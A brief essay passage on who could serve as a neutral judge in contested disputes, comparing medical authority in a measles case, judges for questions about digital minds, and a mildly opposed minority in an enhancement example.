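A neutral judge is the hardest of the three to find. For measles, a court can rely on doctors whose methods most communities accept, though the Mennonites in Gaines County evidently didn't trust them. For digital minds, the judges should come from communities that neither run such minds nor campaign against them, if any exist. In the enhancement example, the most neutral jury might be the 15% who are mildly opposed, since they reject the verdict but don't think it monstrous.
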